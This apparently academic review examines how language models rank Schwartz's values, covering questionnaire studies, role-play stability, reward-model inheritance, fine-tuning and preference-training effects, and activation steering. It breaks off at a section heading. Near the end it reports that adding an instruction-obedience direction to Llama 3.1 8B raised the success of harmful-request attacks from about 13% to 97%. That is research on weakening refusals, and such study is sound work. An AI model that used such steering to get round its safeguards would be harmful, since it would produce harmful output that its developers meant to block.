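Questionnaire studies usually start with an empty chat, but people often raise questions about values mid-conversation. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an unrelated conversation changes the answers of 21 models. A second copy of each model played a human user and opened with a request about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The two copies exchanged three messages, and the researchers then gave the tested model an item from the PVQ-40. They asked every item from the same point in the conversation, so one rating could not influence the next.

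The researchers correlated a model's ranking of the ten values after one topic with its ranking after another, and averaged the results over all pairs of topics. Psychologists call this ipsative stability. When models were given no role, the most stable was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 0.84. Qwen-72B scored 0.73, Mistral-7B-Instruct (version 0.2) 0.48 and Llama 2 70B Chat 0.47. The untuned version of Llama 2 70B scored 0.17.

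For comparison, Kovač and colleagues took figures from two studies that followed people over time. The correlation was 0.66 for children from age 10 to 12, and 0.59 for adults from age 20 to 28. The researchers point out that the comparison favours the models. The young adults had lived through eight years, while the models had only exchanged a few messages about chess or grammar. A model that scores above the human figures therefore isn't necessarily as stable as a person, though one that scores below them is clearly unstable.

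Scores near 0.5 may also reflect agreement on very little. If a model always put the same two values in ninth and tenth place and shuffled the other eight at random, the average Σd² would be 84, and the expected Spearman correlation would be 1 − (6 × 84)/990, or 0.49. The scores of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat could therefore come entirely from ranking the same two values last each time. Mixtral's 0.84 requires much more agreement among the other values.

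This is good evidence that at least some models have a default order that persists when the topic changes. But all the models date from early 2024 or before, and the correlation doesn't measure the effect of rewording the questionnaire. The researchers varied the order of the answer options but calculated stability separately for each ordering, so the score doesn't measure the effect of reordering them.

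### Playing a role

The same models were much less stable when they played different characters. Kovač and colleagues had them play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and, separately, 50 real people. They then ranked the characters on each value and tested whether the ranking stayed the same after different conversations. For example, if Gandalf scores above another character on benevolence after a conversation about grammar, he should still do so after one about chess.

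Mixtral was again the most stable, but its correlation was only 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people, compared with 0.57 and 0.66 in the two human studies. The versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.20 or less on the fictional characters. The conversation therefore changed which characters seemed more benevolent or traditional, even though its topic was unrelated to values.

As conversations grew from three messages to 43, Mixtral's stability across the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, but the order of values within each character stayed stable. Both can happen if the characters become more alike, because the differences between them become so small that chance determines which character ranks higher on a given value.

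A further analysis confirmed that the characters drifted towards a similar profile. Kovač and colleagues suspect that tuning causes this, because it trains models to behave like assistants. That would fit the idea that a model returns to its default profile as a role fades. However, they tested only one model over longer conversations, and characters that become more alike don't necessarily return to the model's default profile.

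The researchers also had the models decide, in character, how many coins to give a beggar. In the more stable models, characters with higher scores for universalism and benevolence gave more, and those with higher scores for power and achievement gave less. A role can affect both the values a model reports and the choices it makes, but the two were only weakly linked, with correlations below 0.3 even for Mixtral. The stability of Mixtral's donations was 0.31, lower than that of its questionnaire answers.

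The models' value profile stays partly the same when their role changes. In Rozen and colleagues' study, anchoring the models on values such as "obeying all rules and laws" raised the average score for power by 0.5 to 0.9 points in all six models at temperature 0, compared with having them answer under a name. Every model still ranked the two kinds of power in the last two places and scored self-direction above tradition.

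The comparison with people depended more on the prompt. When it answered under a name, Llama 3.1 70B appeared to reject power more than people do, scoring 0.56 points lower. With value anchoring, its score rose to −1.38, almost the same as the human score of −1.37, while its ranking of power hardly changed. Some rise was inevitable because two of the 20 anchors described people who value power.

### Whether the answers fit together

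Rozen and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers correlate as people's do, with neighbouring values on the circle rising together and opposite values moving in opposite directions. They compared all five prompts: the plain, name and value-anchoring prompts, one that described a person's age, gender, occupation and hobby, and one that used a short character sketch the model had written.

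For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of the 19 values across the 300 questionnaires. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map, like the plot of human answers that reproduced Schwartz's circle.

A map can face any direction, so the researchers moved and rotated each model's map to match the human one as closely as possible. They then measured how far each value lay from its human position and added up the squared distances:

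misfit = Σ (distance between a value's two positions)²

A perfect match scores 0. These are the scores at temperature 0:

| Model | Plain | Value anchoring | Age, job and hobby | Character sketch | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
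| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | no result | 0.16 | no result | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The plain prompt, the closest to a default, matched people worst in every model with a result. At temperature 0.7 it was still the worst or joint worst in four of the six models. GPT-4's score was especially poor. The usual form of this method scales both maps to the same size, and 19 randomly scattered points would then score about 0.92 on average against the human circle. If the researchers used that form, GPT-4's map resembled the human one no more than random points would.

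Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. The maps are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they depend on differences between completed questionnaires. With the plain prompt at temperature 0, the only planned difference was that half the runs used the male version of the portraits and half the female. If a model gave one fixed set of answers to each version, every pair of values would correlate at exactly 1 or −1, unless a score never changed. In that case the correlation would be undefined, which is why Gemma 2 27B has no result for the plain prompt.

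The human circle comes from thousands of people with different priorities. One person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times in an afternoon probably wouldn't reproduce that circle either, because most of the variation would come from small slips. The poor fit shows that repeating a plain prompt doesn't create a varied population, but the model may still have a default profile.

The researchers found more direct evidence of incoherence with the plain prompt, where some models responded differently to portraits of the same value within one questionnaire. This is a problem even for someone interested only in a single default, because the average of three inconsistent ratings may not describe any priority.

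Value anchoring fits the human data so well because the prompts supply variety that is otherwise missing. Rozen and colleagues found that naming one value also raised the scores of its neighbours on the circle and lowered those of values on the opposite side. Averaged over all the anchors, the scores rose and fell around the circle roughly like a sine wave, though less regularly in Gemma 2 9B. The answers within each anchored questionnaire are therefore coherent, and together the questionnaires reproduce the human correlations.

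This is impressive, since the prompt mentions only one value and the model has to infer the other 18. It shows that the models have learned which values go together, but it doesn't show which ones they favour by default, because a model can play a character whose values differ from its defaults.

### Pressure from the situation and step-by-step reasoning

A prompt can also change the circumstances without changing who is answering. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their invented situations, which varied economic and social pressure. They compared the answers with a neutral baseline and fitted a curve to the size of each shift:

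shift = |χ|p − γp²

Here p is the strength of the pressure, χ is how quickly a value responds to it, and γ is how much the response slows as the pressure grows.

Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism varied most, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Social norms had a significant effect on eight of the ten values and hierarchy on six. Taken at face value, the values that models rank highest are more stable across situations than those they rank lowest.

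The result for power calls for caution. The formula measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so a high sensitivity doesn't show whether pressure made the models favour power more or less. The score for power may also rest on very few questions. In the study's detailed results for two small models, nearly all the scores and shifts for power are close to multiples of one-sixth, as they would be if power were scored by averaging two questions with four options. If the pressure experiment used the same questions, one changed answer could move the score for power considerably, but would barely change the score for a value with dozens of questions.

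The researchers also describe power inconsistently. They call it easily swayed by prompts in this experiment, but later list it among the "deeply rooted" values that require further training to change. They then report that a prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85. The later tests used two small models and different interventions, which may explain some of the conflict, but it remains unclear from the study how stable power's low ranking is.

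Reasoning before answering had a smaller effect. When the researchers added the instruction "Let's think step by step", the average score rose by 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement, and fell by 0.014 for power. Neighbouring answers on a four-option question are 0.33 apart, so the largest of these shifts is about a sixth of that gap. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benevolence score much more on Value Portrait, but the models, questions and scales differ, so neither result establishes how large the effect is in general.

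Reasoning also made the models somewhat less sensitive to their circumstances. Overall sensitivity fell from 1.58 to 1.39, a drop of 12%, though the paper reports 8%. Sensitivity to economic pressure, norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, but sensitivity to risk rose by 13%. Reasoning may therefore make a model's profile steadier in most situations but less steady when the prompt describes danger.

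### One default profile or many

These results could mean that a model has a default profile that roles and situations can temporarily override, or that it has no profile of its own, only a range of possible answers that depend on the prompt. Ye and colleagues note in their review that researchers already use both assumptions, with some treating a model as one individual who should answer consistently and others treating it as a population whose members appear under different prompts.

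Zhang and colleagues combine the two, describing a stable centre with answers that vary around it. They report that 11 of 21 models varied less across situations than the people in any national group did. This supports the idea of a centre, but the comparison favours the models. Each model's score averages over the probabilities of all possible answers, which smooths out variation, while each person gave a single answer to each question. Two recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, varied much more across situations than any of the GPT models.

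The results fit a rough default profile better than a fixed profile or a new one for every prompt. Mixtral kept most of its value ranking across unrelated conversations, which would be hard to explain if every prompt produced a new profile. All six models that Rozen and colleagues tested ranked both kinds of power at or near the bottom, whether the prompt gave them a name or a value anchor. The finer details are much less stable. GPT-4's rank for benevolence-caring shifted, and GPT-5.1's sorts varied with rewording.

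We can therefore be more confident that power ranks low than about exactly where universalism or self-direction ranks, and a ranking from a single prompt deserves little confidence beyond its general pattern. None of these studies gave a 2026 model the PVQ-RR in several wordings and languages without assigning it a role. Doing so would show directly whether default profiles differ more between models than between prompts for the same model.

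## What training data and alignment tuning contribute

Nearly every chat model given Schwartz's questionnaire ranked power at or near the bottom, even when the prompt changed, so the cause probably lies in how developers build the models. The low ranking could come from the text a base model learns from, the example answers that teach it to behave as an assistant, the preference judgements that refine its answers, or the guidelines in which developers describe the behaviour they want.

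Some researchers have changed one part of training while holding the others constant, which is the best way to find a cause, but they measured things like word preferences or political stances rather than Schwartz's values. The studies that measured Schwartz's values compared published models, which usually differ in several ways at once.

### Text prediction

A base model could learn this tilt in values just by predicting what people write. People rank power last, and they may condemn it more strongly in writing than in private, since few authors openly recommend dominating others. Published text may also praise fairness and independent thought more often than obedience to custom. These claims about the training text are plausible but conjectural.

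The six text classifiers that took the PVQ-RR are some evidence against the idea that the tilt comes from training text, because they had no alignment tuning and didn't show the tilt. But they also differed from chat models in other ways, so their results show only that learning from text doesn't always produce it.

If models get their values from their training text, models trained on different languages might have different values. Segerer expected DeepSeek R1, described in the study as trained mainly on Chinese text, to follow a more collectivist pattern than Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT 4o, with more weight on self-transcendence and less on self-enhancement.

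Only the second prediction held. In Segerer's regression, self-transcendence portraits had about 3.5 times the odds of a higher rating compared with openness portraits across the three models, and DeepSeek did not clearly differ from the others. For self-enhancement portraits, DeepSeek's odds were multiplied by a further factor of about 0.12. The 95% interval for that factor runs from about 0.005 to 0.91, so the true difference could be very large or slight. The test was also one-tailed, meaning it tested only for a difference in the predicted direction.

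The same regression found almost no difference between conservation and openness (a factor of 1.00, interval 0.64 to 1.55). These are broad groups, so the models may still have rated self-direction above tradition. But the result doesn't support the idea that models generally prefer openness to conservation.

DeepSeek's own explanations suggest that its self-enhancement ratings may instead be low because its developers trained it to deny having ambitions, whatever language it learned from. When asked about a portrait of someone who wants to impress others, it replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also said that it had no personal desire to impress people, but it gave a different rating, "a little like me", reasoning that its developers judge its performance.

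Segerer acknowledges that the study can't distinguish between these explanations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini differ in their training text, design, tuning and developers, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Chinese respondents also put both power values last, as people elsewhere do, so it isn't obvious that Chinese text would lower the priority of power in particular. In the study of 106 models, another DeepSeek model had achievement among its top three values, though that study used very different questions.

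### Values that reward models inherit

Giving different base models exactly the same further training is a better test of the base model's influence. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train an assistant. They usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one.

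The researchers first examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. For each question, each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The researchers then used a list of 263 words that psychologists associate with agency (pursuing individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success") or communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "family").

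Llama reward models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma reward models did. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the top ten answers in both families. On average, the top ten contained 5 communion and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

The same split appeared in the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns. Llama favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion in both the tuned and base versions, so the preference existed before alignment tuning, at least in these two models.

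The researchers then trained their own reward models from the tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. Training on more data shrank it further, but removing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either family.

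This matters because the base model can influence a finished assistant twice. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the relative probability of two answers A and B changes as follows:

P(A)/P(B) after training = P(A)/P(B) before training × e^(β(r_A − r_B))

Here r is the reward for each answer and β is how strongly training follows the rewards. Suppose a model is three times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love". If the reward model scores the two words equally, training will not change that ratio. To make the words equally likely, β(r_love − r_freedom) would have to reach ln 3, or about 1.1. A reward model that came from the same base model may score "freedom" higher, which would widen the gap.

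This is the strongest evidence that values can carry over from a base model, because the preference data were identical. It doesn't show which text caused the difference, since Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their training text. The trained reward models also started from tuned versions, so Meta's and Google's earlier tuning could explain some of the gap between them. The comparison of base versions makes it unlikely that tuning explains the whole gap.

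Agency and communion also fit models' default value rankings poorly. Agency covers both freedom and success. It therefore combines self-direction, which models tend to rank high, with achievement and power, which they tend to rank low. Communion is closest to benevolence. A model could move towards agency by valuing independence more, seeking power more, or both.

The questionnaire results confirm that a model family's value priorities can't be inferred from its one-word answers. When Rozen and colleagues had models answer under a name, the two Gemma 2 models averaged 1.60 on self-direction and the two Llama 3.1 models only 0.97. Gemma gave more weight to independent thought and action, even though it prefers "love" to "freedom" as a one-word answer. The evidence from reward models therefore supports the general claim that base models pass on values, but it doesn't show that they pass on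 the tilt.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Comparing a base model with its tuned version removes most of the differences between model families. Zhang and colleagues did this for Bloom, Llama and Qwen models, using their scores based on the World Values Survey. They plotted each model's answers in different situations as a cloud of points on a two-dimensional map that also showed the human respondents.

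In the three pairs that the researchers highlight (Bloom 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), tuning moved the centre of the cloud and made it smaller, which means the tuned models answered more consistently across situations. This fits the earlier finding that the chat version of Llama 2 70B kept its ranking of the values across conversations better than the untuned version. Tuning may make a ranking steadier without determining which values come first.

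Zhang and colleagues conclude that the direction in which tuning moves a model depends on how the company tunes it. They report that tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards people and earlier Llama models in a direction well away from people, with newer Llama models deviating less. Their detailed figures don't support this. The table shows the distance between each cloud's centre and the human centre for models of similar size.

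| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 5.42 | 5.54 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7.11 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.07 | 4.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.62 | 1.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.26 | 4.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.70 | 7.74 |

Of the 18 Qwen models with both untuned and tuned versions, nine ended up closer to people after tuning and nine further away. Of six Llama models, two ended up closer. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers cite as a newer model that deviates less, moved away from people more than any other Llama model. The evidence shows that tuning changes the models' answers, but it doesn't show that tuning shifts each model family in its own direction.

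The study also measures the shift by the change in distance from the human centre, which can be misleading. Llama 2 13B was 1.62 from the centre before tuning and 1.78 after, a change of only 0.16, but the two points could be up to 3.4 apart if they were on opposite sides of the centre. The map also distorts distances, because the method that produced it (UMAP) keeps similar profiles close together but preserves longer distances poorly. Above all, a position on the map doesn't show which of the ten values rose or fell, so these results can't show whether tuning lowered power or raised universalism.

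In a comparison of successive generations, newer models' answers also clustered more tightly. The clearest example is the change from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5. However, GPT-2 is a base model, while OpenAI tuned GPT-5 as an assistant and trained it on far more text, so either difference could explain the tighter clustering. The models' distance from people did not increase steadily across generations. It was 4.82 for GPT-2, 5.28 for GPT-4o, 3.88 for GPT-5 and 4.83 for GPT-5.2.

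Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models develop consistent values as a by-product of compressing their training text. By one estimate, a model can memorise only about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the text exceeds the model's capacity, the model must discard details and keep general patterns, which would include ways of judging right and wrong. They add that larger models have more concentrated values.

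Their own figures for spread give this little support. The spread averages 0.19 for the 12 closed models in their main comparison and 0.11 for the 10 open ones, even though they describe the closed models as larger. Without the two Claude models, which varied the most, the closed-model average falls to 0.13. Even if compression did make values more consistent, it wouldn't explain why models favour universalism rather than power, because a model could compress its text into a consistent preference for either.

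### Example answers

Alignment tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If the examples are polite, fair-minded and careful to leave decisions to the user, the model may learn those priorities along with the style. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how much this stage matters by measuring models repeatedly during training.

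The researchers trained each of four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on two datasets: WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by a language model. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions about 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side.

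The choice of training examples made a large difference. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. With WildChat, the model was nearly at its most neutral after 9% of the training steps.

After training, each model's answers resembled its examples. The researchers classified the relevant answers in the two collections and found that 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither collection was designed to teach political views. Since the base model and training method were the same, the comparison is good evidence that ordinary example answers can change what a model says about contested subjects.

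It also suggests one reason models from different companies might resemble each other. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned, so a model that learns from WildChat copies the habits of another company's assistant. If many developers train on text written by chatbots, one early model's value profile could spread to later models. Neither this experiment nor the questionnaire studies test this possibility.

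The stances relate only indirectly to Schwartz's values. A person may support immigration out of concern for others or because newcomers help the economy. A neutral answer is particularly hard to interpret, since it might reflect tolerance, caution or a rule against taking sides. The experiment shows that example answers can quickly shape an assistant's positions, but it does not show whether they also lower its rating of a portrait about commanding others.

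### Preference training

After training a model on example answers, developers usually train it on comparisons between answers. This could produce the tilt if raters prefer answers that sound fair and respectful to ones that sound domineering. But Bhatia and colleagues continued training their models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that this stage rarely changes a model's values.

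The experiments used three training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate reward model and limits how far the model being trained can move from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of a supportive answer.

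| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Some of these changes are minimal, as the researchers say, but the largest, 0.27, is greater than the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration. Ordinary preference data can therefore move some stances noticeably. Support rose on all three topics, though, so the models may have become more agreeable in general rather than adopted particular values.

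Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the preference data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style, so a model could learn little about values from them.

To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. When supportive replies were preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO didn't change it. PPO had more effect when the researchers loosened its limit on how far the model could move from its starting point. Preference training can reshape a model's stances, but the result depends on the training method and on how clearly the data contrast opposing stances.

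In a study of reward models, Christian and colleagues found that differences between base models can survive a great deal of preference training, while Bhatia and colleagues found that a small set of examples quickly changes what a model says. Both findings could hold if the answers in most preference pairs express similar values, because training on them would then leave earlier differences largely in place, wherever those came from. The two studies measured different things, however, so this is only a possible explanation.

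### Which values appear in preference data

A more direct approach is to look for values in the training data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. They used seven categories drawn from academic writing on ethics and human values.

| Category | Share of texts |
|---|---|
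| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

The two categories about information make up more than two-thirds of the texts. The two closest to universalism, one on tolerance and one on justice and rights, together make up less than 11%. Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole dataset and two others, WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM. Information and knowledge were the most common categories in all three. Human reviewers checked 500 results and agreed with the classifier on 84% of them.

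On the face of it, these datasets seem an unlikely source of a strong preference for universalism. However, a value's share of the texts is a poor guide to what a model learns from them. Obi and colleagues combined the preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, while preference training depends on the difference between the two. A reward model typically learns from this formula:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

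If both answers in a pair are equally informative, that quality adds about the same amount to their reward scores, r_A and r_B, and cancels out when the scores are compared. Suppose this happens in 370 of 1,000 pairs, and that in 30 others only one answer respects people's rights. If raters choose that answer in 28 of those 30, the pairs train the reward model to give higher scores for respecting rights but not for being informative, so the rarer value would have more influence on the assistant.

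The seven categories also miss much of the tilt. None corresponds to power or tradition, so the labels can't show whether raters reject answers that express those values. Information seeking doesn't necessarily indicate self-direction, since someone who asks for a recipe may not be expressing a wish for independent thought. Each text also received only one label, so any second value it expressed went unrecorded.

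A better audit would label the two answers in each pair separately for all ten of Schwartz's values. It would then count how often raters chose the answer that expressed more of each value. If raters usually rejected answers that favoured power but had no consistent preference on tradition, preference training could well explain why models put so much less weight on power than people do, but often put about as much on tradition.

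### Written guidelines

Developers also publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These affect a model mainly through the other training stages, where a company can use them to write or select example answers and to tell raters which answers to prefer. In a method called Constitutional AI, a language model applies the written principles and does much of the rating in place of people.

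A company's guidelines could easily contribute to the tilt in its model's values. An instruction to treat everyone fairly resembles universalism, one to respect users' decisions resembles self-direction, and an instruction against acquiring power is nearly the opposite of the power portraits. But these resemblances are only suggestive. People also rank power last without having read any company's guidelines, and both the guidelines and the model may reflect ideas already common in the training text.

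The matches are also less close than they seem. The self-direction portraits describe a person who wants to form his own views, and valuing one's own independence is different from respecting a user's. A model that always defers to its users could reasonably rate itself low on these portraits. Similarly, a rule about treating people fairly wouldn't explain GPT-4's extra weight on universalism, which came mostly from concern for nature.

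The four chatbots that first showed the tilt were on the market in August 2023, so guidelines that a company wrote in 2026 can't have caused their value profiles. Earlier documents might have, but to check this, researchers would need to compare each model with the guidelines its developer was using when it trained that model.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) selected 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families on one value at a time and measured how training on each value affected the others.

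One version of the experiment began by training each base model to follow instructions, using 19,748 examples from which another model had removed anything related to the 66 values. Separate copies were then trained with DPO, each on 4,000 preference pairs for one value. Public preference datasets had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values, so the other 17 may be hard to learn from such data, even if a company lists them in its guidelines.

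To measure the effects, the researchers used 11,188 invented scenarios in which a model has to choose between two actions that serve different values. If a model sided with a value in a fraction a of the relevant scenarios before training, and in a larger fraction a′ afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a)

This is the share of the possible increase that the training achieved. If a model sided with honesty 60% of the time, and training on fairness raised this to 70%, the effect would be 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. When support falls, the formula divides the change by the starting rate, a, so −1 means the model never sides with the value after training.

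Training on one value consistently increased support for it, but also changed support for others. These side effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how similar the values' written descriptions were. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

This seriously weakens any attempt to explain the tilt by comparing documents. A guideline that never mentions power could still lower a model's score for it, and one that praises tolerance might affect universalism less than its wording suggests. The experiment supports the claim that deliberate training on written values changes a model's choices, but it doesn't show how much a company's complete guidelines shaped any commercial model's profile, because companies train on many values at once, alongside other data.

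### An experiment that would separate the stages

The clearest way to find out when the tilt appears would be to give one open model the same questionnaire at every stage of its training. The model would need published checkpoints (intermediate versions) and training data, so Olmo 3 is one possibility. Researchers would use the PVQ-RR with several wordings and no assigned role, and centre the scores each time.

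Because a base model may not answer the questions, researchers would use the probabilities that the model gives to the six ratings, at every checkpoint, instead of asking it to write one down. Its rating for a portrait would be

1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅ + 6 × p₆

A base model that doesn't understand the task might give each rating the same probability. Every portrait would then score 3.5, and every centred score would be zero. The first example answers might reveal the model's existing tilt toward certain values just by teaching it how to use the scale, and readers could mistakenly conclude that the examples had created the tilt.

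Liu and colleagues' value-neutral examples offer a way round this. They teach a model to follow instructions while leaving out most of what might teach it values. Imagine that researchers got the following results, using the gap between universalism and power as their measure. (The gap among people is about 1.6.)

| Checkpoint | Universalism minus power (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 |
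| After value-neutral examples | 1.3 |
| After ordinary example answers | 1.7 |
| After preference training | 2.0 |

Most of the gap would then have appeared once the model could use the scale, before it had seen examples chosen for their values, which would suggest that it had learned the ranking from text. The later stages would have taken the gap slightly beyond the human level. If the gap had instead stayed at 0.2 until the model was trained on the ordinary examples, those examples would be the more likely cause. Neutral examples may also convey some values through their tone, so researchers would want to repeat the test with different sets.

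A single sequence of checkpoints also wouldn't show whether the effect of one stage depends on the stage before it. Bhatia and colleagues found that the effect of DPO depended on which stance the example answers had already taught. Preference training might therefore add 0.3 after one set of examples and 1.0 after another. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers would have to train several copies of the same base model, giving some different examples, some different preference data and some only one of the two stages. They could also compare copies whose preference data follow a written guideline with copies trained on ordinary ratings.

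This design would show that the tilt was already present in the base model, but not which text produced it. To identify the text, researchers would need to train models from scratch on different collections, for example with and without news, fiction or religious writing, and keep everything else the same. Using small models would make this affordable, though their value profiles might not match those of larger ones.

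## How default values are represented inside a model and how far they can be changed

A questionnaire records only what a model writes. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also examine the calculations behind its answers, and alter those calculations to see whether the answers change.

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment in a text and updates the list at each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 numbers. Many researchers think that a model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of these activations, so that shifting them in that direction makes the concept more prominent in the output.

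Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had the models answer 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. The researchers averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

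direction = (average when the answer expresses the value) − (average when it doesn't)

Imagine a model with only two activations. If they average 3 and 1 in answers that express tradition, and 2 and 1 in the rest, the direction is (1, 0), so only the first number is related to tradition. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the direction while it writes:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

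A larger α has a stronger effect but can damage the model's other abilities, and a negative α pushes the model away from the value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used an α of 4, the highest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by fewer than five points.

Steering is a stronger test than detection, because the directions that best detect a value are not necessarily the ones that most affect what the model writes. A classifier trained on the same activations could recognise very accurately whether an answer expressed a value, but adding its direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire ratings by only 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference between average activations.

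### Default values and values in the prompt

The researchers found two directions for each value. The default direction, which they call intrinsic, came from answers to questions without any added instructions. The prompted direction came from answers to the same questions after the model had been told that it held the value. The two overlapped for every value, so the researchers also tested what each could do without the other. If d is the default direction and p the prompted one, the part of d that p doesn't share is

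d − [(d · p) ÷ (p · p)] × p

where the dot product, d · p, measures how far the two point the same way. The table shows how much each direction changed Qwen2.5-7B's scores for the value it was meant to raise, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire ratings (1 to 6) | Free-form answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
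| Default, without the shared part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the shared part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

An increase of 1.74 is nearly two steps on the questionnaire's scale. The directions came from English answers but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they capture more than particular English words. But the ratings are not centred, so some of the increase could come from the model rating every portrait higher.

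Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted direction contains extra information, because it keeps much more of its effect than the default direction when the part they share is removed. On the questionnaire, the prompted direction keeps 73% of its effect and the default direction keeps 27%. But in Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers, both keep about half. Llama 3.1 8B's free-form answers are better evidence for the conclusion. At an α of 2, the default direction loses nearly all its effect without the shared part, while the prompted direction keeps about two-fifths.

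The shared parts of the ten directions also resemble Schwartz's circle. In a two-dimensional plot that captured 72.5% of their variation, the values grouped roughly by higher-order value. The differences between default and prompted directions showed no such arrangement. This suggests that the shared parts represent what the values mean, but it doesn't show which values the model favours.

For each of the ten values, the researchers subtracted the default direction from the prompted one, and the differences pointed in similar directions. They suspected that this common direction reflected obedience to instructions, and tested it on harmful requests paired with prompts urging the model to comply. Adding the direction raised the success rate of these attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 13.3% to 97.2% on one set of requests and from 23.8% to 90.4% on another.

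When a study gives a model a value and then measures its answers, part of the change in those answers may be greater willingness to follow instructions. For example, if a model told to value power rates the power portraits highly, its representation of power may have changed much less than its ratings did.

### What the default directions contain

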